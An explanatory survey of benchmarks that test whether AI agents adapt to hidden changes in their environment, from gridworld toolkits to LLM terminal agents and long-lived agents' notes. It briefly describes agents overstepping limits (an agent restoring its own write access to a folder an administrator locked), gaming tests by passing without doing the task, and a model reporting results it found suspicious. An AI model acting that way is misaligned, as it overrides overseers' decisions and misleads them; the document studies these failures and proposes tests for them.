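For the door robot, the test might go as follows:

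1. The robot makes trips through the normal building until its performance is steady.
2. The tester chooses a change, such as locking the door, and confirms that the robot can still reach the desk but that its old strategy will fail.
3. Before a randomly chosen trip, the tester makes the change without announcing it.
4. The robot keeps making trips until its performance is steady again.
5. The tester unlocks the door, again without notice, and goes on measuring.

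The robot has to be competent before the change, because a robot that always takes the detour shows no drop in performance when somebody locks the door. The tester also needs to check that the change can show how well a robot adapts. If builders have closed the detour as well, every robot fails, and if the tester only repaints the corridor, nearly every robot passes.

Suppose the robot tries the door up to five times per trip and switches to the detour after failing on three trips. From then on, it tries the door once every 15 trips. The test would give these results:

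| Measure | Result for the door robot |
|---|---|
| Level before the change | 6.11 steps per trip |
| Immediate drop | Trips grow by 17 steps, to 23 |
| Detection delay | 3 trips |
| Recovery time | 3 trips |
| Final level | 12.47 steps, where the best possible is 12 |
| Return of the old regime | Back to 6.11 steps after about 8 trips on average |

The detection delay equals the recovery time here because the robot already knows the detour. A learner such as WorldCloner, which has to retrain its policy after correcting its model, recovers long after it detects the change. The tester should compare final performance with the best possible after the change, since 12.47 steps is twice the old length but nearly optimal.

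An average over the whole run can hide all of this. Suppose the door is locked for only the last 50 of 1,000 trips, and the tester ends any trip after 100 steps. A robot that keeps trying the locked door averages 10.8 steps, which looks better than the 12 steps of a robot that always takes the detour and always arrives. For this reason, Run and Ding argue that average return doesn't establish adaptation. They recommend separately reporting recovery after the change and sensitivity to outdated information.

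Recovery time can mislead when it leaves out the runs that never recover. In Balloch's experiments, adaptive efficiency is the number of steps from the change until the agent's performance settles again, counting only the runs where it does settle. A method that recovers quickly in three runs out of ten and never in the other seven would therefore score better on this measure than one that recovers more slowly every time. Balloch also reports how often each method recovered, and the two figures are best read together.

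### NovGrid, NovelGym and NS-Gym

Researchers used to build their own changing environments, which made results hard to compare. Three toolkits now supply ready-made ones. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, add changes to MiniGrid, a popular set of small gridworlds with doors, keys and lava. They sort the changes by what happens to the best solution:

| Kind of change | Best solution afterwards | Example | An agent that doesn't adapt |
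|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Longer | A door needs two keys instead of one | Fails or takes longer |
| Delta | Equally long, but different | Another key opens the door | Fails, though it could regain its old score |
| Shortcut | Shorter | A locked door is now always unlocked | Keeps its old score |

Locking the robot's door is a barrier, and unlocking it again is a shortcut. A shortcut causes no drop in performance, so the tester can only detect a failure to adapt from the agent's final performance. Balloch later gave eleven exploration methods the same kinds of test. When lava became safe to cross, only some of the methods ever found the shorter route.

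NovGrid includes eleven ready-made changes, some to objects and some to actions, such as a "forward" command that moves the agent two cells. The tester chooses the episode in which the change begins, and the agent isn't told. The change takes effect when the grid resets, so the standard version can't show what happens if somebody locks a door while the agent is walking towards it.

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a longer task in which an agent collects wood, diamonds and platinum and crafts them into a pogo stick. A tester can change the layout, the objects, the crafting recipes, the available actions, their effects or their costs, and can combine these changes. NovelGym is suited to comparing planners, reinforcement learning agents and hybrids of the two because they can all attempt the same task.

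Such comparisons need care, because whether a change is new depends on the agent. In an example from Goel and colleagues, flipping a room disrupts an agent that has memorised the layout, but perhaps not one that steers by distance sensors. The second agent hasn't adapted better, since nothing it relied on has changed.

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets a tester decide separately when a quantity changes and how. For example, gravity might change by a random amount every third time step while a pole grows steadily heavier. Changes can occur mid-episode. A planner can search only a frozen copy of the environment, so it can't discover future changes through simulation.

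NS-Gym also lets the tester control how much the agent knows. The agent may receive no notice, a flag that something has changed, the size of the change, or an up-to-date model. Running the same agent at each level shows how much it depends on the oracles in the designer's list. Many published methods assume such help. Of the eleven earlier problem settings that Keplinger and colleagues compare, six notify the agent of a change, and two of those six also reveal the new conditions.

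### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Language-model agents are harder to test this way. In these agents, a large language model such as GPT-5.5 chooses every action, for instance the next command to type into a computer's terminal. The actions have no written preconditions, and a task may have dozens of solutions, so a change that ruins one agent's strategy might not affect another's.

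Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, deal with this by starting from successful runs. Their program, AGNI, uses GPT-5.5 for every role and works as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. An analyser reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted about the files, the tools, the permissions and the effects of commands.
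3. A generator proposes changes that would each make one of these assumptions false.
4. AGNI builds the changed environment and an adapted solution. The adapted solution must pass the task's tests, and the original solution must fail them.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, and every successful one must show signs of adaptation. AGNI rejects the change if any attempt tries to pass the tests without doing the task.

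The instructions and tests stay the same. In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, which earlier successful runs had done with a standard command called nohup. AGNI put a script in front of nohup that blocks the launch. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, started the server without nohup, checked that it responded, and passed all three tests. In another, it kept retrying with nohup and failed all three.

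Some changes produce no error message. In another task, the agent had to count the lines in log files that contained words such as "ERROR". AGNI stored the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search returned zero matches. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted correctly. In another, GPT-5.5, generally the stronger model, identified the zero counts as suspicious but repeated the search and reported them anyway.

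Singh and colleagues tested seven models on tasks from three sets: 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model attempted each task five times. The table gives success rates in per cent, before and after the change:

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
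| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

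The difference between the two rates is the adaptation gap. It averages 30.7 percentage points on Endless Terminals, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2. The gap on Terminal-Bench 2 is smaller partly because the original success rate is lower, which leaves less room for a drop. As a share of the original success rate, the losses are 37%, 41% and 29%, in the same order.

Ordinary test scores would not have predicted these results well. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points before the changes and trailed it by 12 afterwards. The changes came from GPT-5.5's strategies, but they were relevant to the other models too, since between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs across the three sets encountered the part that had changed.

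More reasoning between actions helped some models. On Endless Terminals, raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and reduced its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort (74.7%) and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

To adapt, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find out what has changed, and revise its strategy. Singh and colleagues used two methods on the Endless Terminals tasks to find out which of these steps agents do poorly.

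In one experiment, the instructions stated the change but gave no advice on how to respond to it. This recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore comes from not knowing what has changed. The rest may come from poor revisions, or from the changed tasks taking more work. However, agents that are told what changed don't have to notice or diagnose it themselves, so this experiment can't separate failures to notice a change from failures to diagnose it. Telling the agent only that something had changed, as the flag in NS-Gym does, could separate them.

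The other way was to have GPT-5.5 read the runs and judge how far each one got. For two of the models, the shares of all runs on changed tasks were:

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that recognition doesn't explain the difference between the models, since both recognised changes equally often. In a quarter of its runs, Grok-4.20 recognised the change but didn't diagnose it, and in another 8% it reached diagnosis but not revision. The less adaptable models also retried failed approaches more often and gave up sooner.

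By the same figures, GPT-5.5 seems to have a different weak step, which is recognising the change. In almost every run where it recognised a change, it went on to revise its strategy. It failed in about a quarter of all runs, and the 19% in which it never recognised a change probably account for most of those failures. Revising the strategy seems to work well. If nearly all successful runs included a revision, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 96% of the runs where it revised its strategy and Grok-4.20 in about 75%, close to their success rates of 97.0% and 71.9% on the original tasks. The changes may have been easier in those runs, though, and GPT-5.5 judged all the runs, including its own.

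### Information that agents see and don't use

An agent can fail to notice evidence that is on its screen. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to each task into the agent's environment, either as a file named solution.sh or as a command listed in the help text. They counted how often the agent came across the solution and how often it opened or ran it. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that they had trained further, with ten attempts per task.

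| Benchmark | Type of task | Runs that came across the solution | Runs that opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal commands | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Everyday tasks in simulated apps | Over 90% | Under 7% |

On AppWorld, the help text described a command that returned the complete solution to the task. GPT-OSS-120B saw this text in 97.5% of its runs but used the command in only 0.5%. Its success rate rose only from 40.5% to 43.1%, although following the solution would have guaranteed success.

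An agent might also leave such a file alone because using it looks like cheating. AGNI would probably have rejected a task in which the agent copied an answer, whereas Engländer and colleagues count leaving the file alone as a lack of curiosity. Some of their results do suggest inattention. With more reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B opened or ran the solution in 37% of its Terminal-Bench runs instead of 11%, mostly because it used more of the solutions it found. Instructions to investigate every discovered file also increased use of the solutions, and the most effective wording improved scores on the original Terminal-Bench, where there was no solution to copy.

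When Engländer and colleagues gave agents a file editor as well as the command line, the agents repaired more software but were less likely to open a solution they had found. They attribute this to agents with a specialised tool falling back on a familiar routine and looking around less. A designer who adds tools to an agent should therefore repeat the hidden-change test, even if ordinary scores have gone up.

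These solutions were present from the start, so the experiment is closest to a test with a shortcut that the agent has never learned about. It is weaker evidence about barriers, where a failed command is hard for the agent to miss.

### Changes during an episode

In AGNI's tasks, the environment has already changed when the agent begins. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a game that changes repeatedly during a run. The agent must collect three pieces of a key on a grid and leave through a door, and it sees only the 25 cells around it. Every 25 steps, the reliability of actions and the energy they use can change. Every 50 steps, the game moves the agent to another place. Every 100 steps, the agent's abilities drift, so its moves fail more often or its sensors use more energy.

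Five models each played 50 games on each grid size. The best success rate was 50% on the 6-by-6 grid, 42% on the 8-by-8 and 38% on the 10-by-10. The ranking changed with grid size. GPT-5.2 was close to the top on the smallest grid, with 48%, but fell to 26% on the largest, behind GPT-5 mini with 30%. With 50 games, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

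These figures are weak evidence about adaptation by themselves, because the main experiment has no version without changes. Partial vision, false readings and spreading hazards would make the game hard even if the rules stayed fixed. The changes also aren't fully hidden, because the prompt includes a warning that the world may change, and shifts can appear in the event log. On the smallest grid, winning games averaged 23 to 43 steps for every model except Qwen3, which won only once. Most of these wins therefore probably came before the agent's abilities had started to drift.

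Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested single disturbances with everything else switched off. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every 10 steps, perhaps because this took it to new parts of the grid without it having to navigate there. But each setting had only five games, so one game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points. The result is a reason to include a control without disturbances in every test, since some disturbances may help the agent.

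### Notes that go out of date

An agent that works in the same environment for months can keep notes on what it has learned. Those notes are its model of the environment, and a hidden change makes part of them wrong. Success on a single task doesn't show whether the agent has corrected its notes. For example, it might find that a delivery folder has moved and complete the task, but leave the old path in its notes.

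Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, examined agents' notes as well as their results. They built 18 simulated applications, such as a cinema booking system and a course registration system, with a total of 352 tasks. In each application, the agent worked through 16, 24 or 32 tasks in a row, with one to three unannounced changes along the way. A limit on queries prevented it from rediscovering everything each time. Each of the 20 models went through every series twice, once keeping its notes and once losing them after each task.

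These models include several that are newer than any in the AGNI study. The table gives scores from 0 to 100:

| Model | Tasks without notes | Tasks with notes | First task after a change | New facts in the notes after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 30.3 | 17.5 |

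Notes helped every model, and the newer models did better than GPT-5.5 throughout. Even Gemini 4 Argon, the best scorer, fell 31 points below its own average on the first task after a change, when it had recorded little more than a third of the new facts.

To separate poor revision from poor learning, Huang and colleagues followed 487 cases in which a model's notes had been correct before the change. The notes contained 21% of the replacement facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. They retained between 88% and 91% of the still-valid facts throughout. The agents seldom damaged good notes, but they often left outdated ones in place. Part of the delay comes from the test's design, because an agent can't record a new fact until a task exposes it.

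More activity didn't always lead to better notes. On the first task after a change, GPT-5.5 used more rounds of tool calls than before but tried to update its notes slightly less often. By the fourth affected task, the advantage of having notes had almost fully returned when resources had moved or had new identifiers, but it was still 9 points below its earlier level when a different tool or sequence of tools was needed.

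GPT-6 Astra judged the contents of the notes, although it was also one of the 20 models. Deterministic programs scored the tasks, so the drop in scores after a change doesn't depend on GPT-6 Astra's judgement.

Two other benchmarks give similar results. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) removes the names and descriptions from an agent's tools, so the agent has to find out by trial what each one does. The paper reports that models build and maintain an accurate map of the tools but fail to use it to work out new rules when the environment shifts. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), hidden rules drift and the agent decides when to look for evidence. Current agents did poorly even though the changes always stayed within one family of rules.

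The largest avoidable loss comes at diagnosis for weaker models and earlier for GPT-5.5, when it fails to treat what it sees as a sign of change. Once an agent knows the cause, revising the current plan is usually the easiest step. Agents revise their notes much less reliably, and an agent that doesn't will be surprised by the same change on its next task.

### Training on changed tasks

Ordinary training doesn't repair this. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 unchanged terminal tasks with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and ECHO. On Endless Terminals, both methods raised success on original and changed tasks, but they widened the gap between them:

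| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| GRPO, unchanged tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| ECHO, unchanged tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| GRPO, half the tasks changed | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| GRPO, the same tasks in both forms | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| The same, with a stated purpose for each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

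The percentage-point gap between original and changed tasks can be misleading when success on the original tasks rises so much. Before training, the model solved changed tasks about 20% as often as original ones. After GRPO this ratio was still 20%, so the model had become more competent but no more adaptable. After ECHO it was 38%, so the model had become more adaptable even though the gap widened.

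Replacing half of the training tasks with changed ones more than doubled GRPO's success on new changed tasks, with almost no loss on the original ones. Singh and colleagues gained a further 8 points by having the model label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. However, a model can learn to produce the right labels without getting better at the actions they describe. Rewarding particular patterns of labels added at most one more point, and one such reward lowered success on changed tasks to 25%.

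The evidence for wider benefits is weak. On TB-Lite, which supplied none of the training tasks, success on changed tasks nearly doubled but remained very low, rising from 2.7% to 5.0%. The same program generated the changes for both training and testing, so the model may have learned what AGNI's changes tend to look like.

Engländer and colleagues found a related effect of narrow training. They trained one version of their model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the solutions in place. The version trained on AppWorld succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the solution less often. With ten attempts at each task, the broadly trained version solved more tasks (69.0% against 65.8%). Training that improves an agent's single-attempt success on familiar tasks may leave it with fewer other approaches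 to try.

### What the scores leave out

AGNI uses only changes chosen to break a strategy, so its results don't predict how often agents will fail in ordinary use. If such a change affected 1% of real tasks like those in Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5's overall success rate would fall only from 97.0% to 96.8%. AGNI also leaves out the hardest changes, because it keeps a changed task only if GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight attempts. Singh and colleagues add that their results don't cover several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended deployment.

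A more serious limitation is that a run counts as a success whenever the agent completes the original task, even if it does so by undoing the change. Singh and colleagues give the example of a folder that has become read-only, where the agent could restore its own write access. That is a sensible repair if the setting is a fault, but an administrator might have made the folder read-only to protect the files during a backup. The agent would then have overridden a deliberate decision, and the test would still count the run as a success.

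A tester can cover both cases with two versions of the task. In one, the folder is read-only because of a faulty setting that the agent has permission to correct. In the other, a notice beside the folder forbids changes until the backup finishes, and the agent passes only if it waits, saves its work somewhere permitted or asks the administrator. An agent that restores write access in both versions has learned to get past obstacles without checking why they exist.
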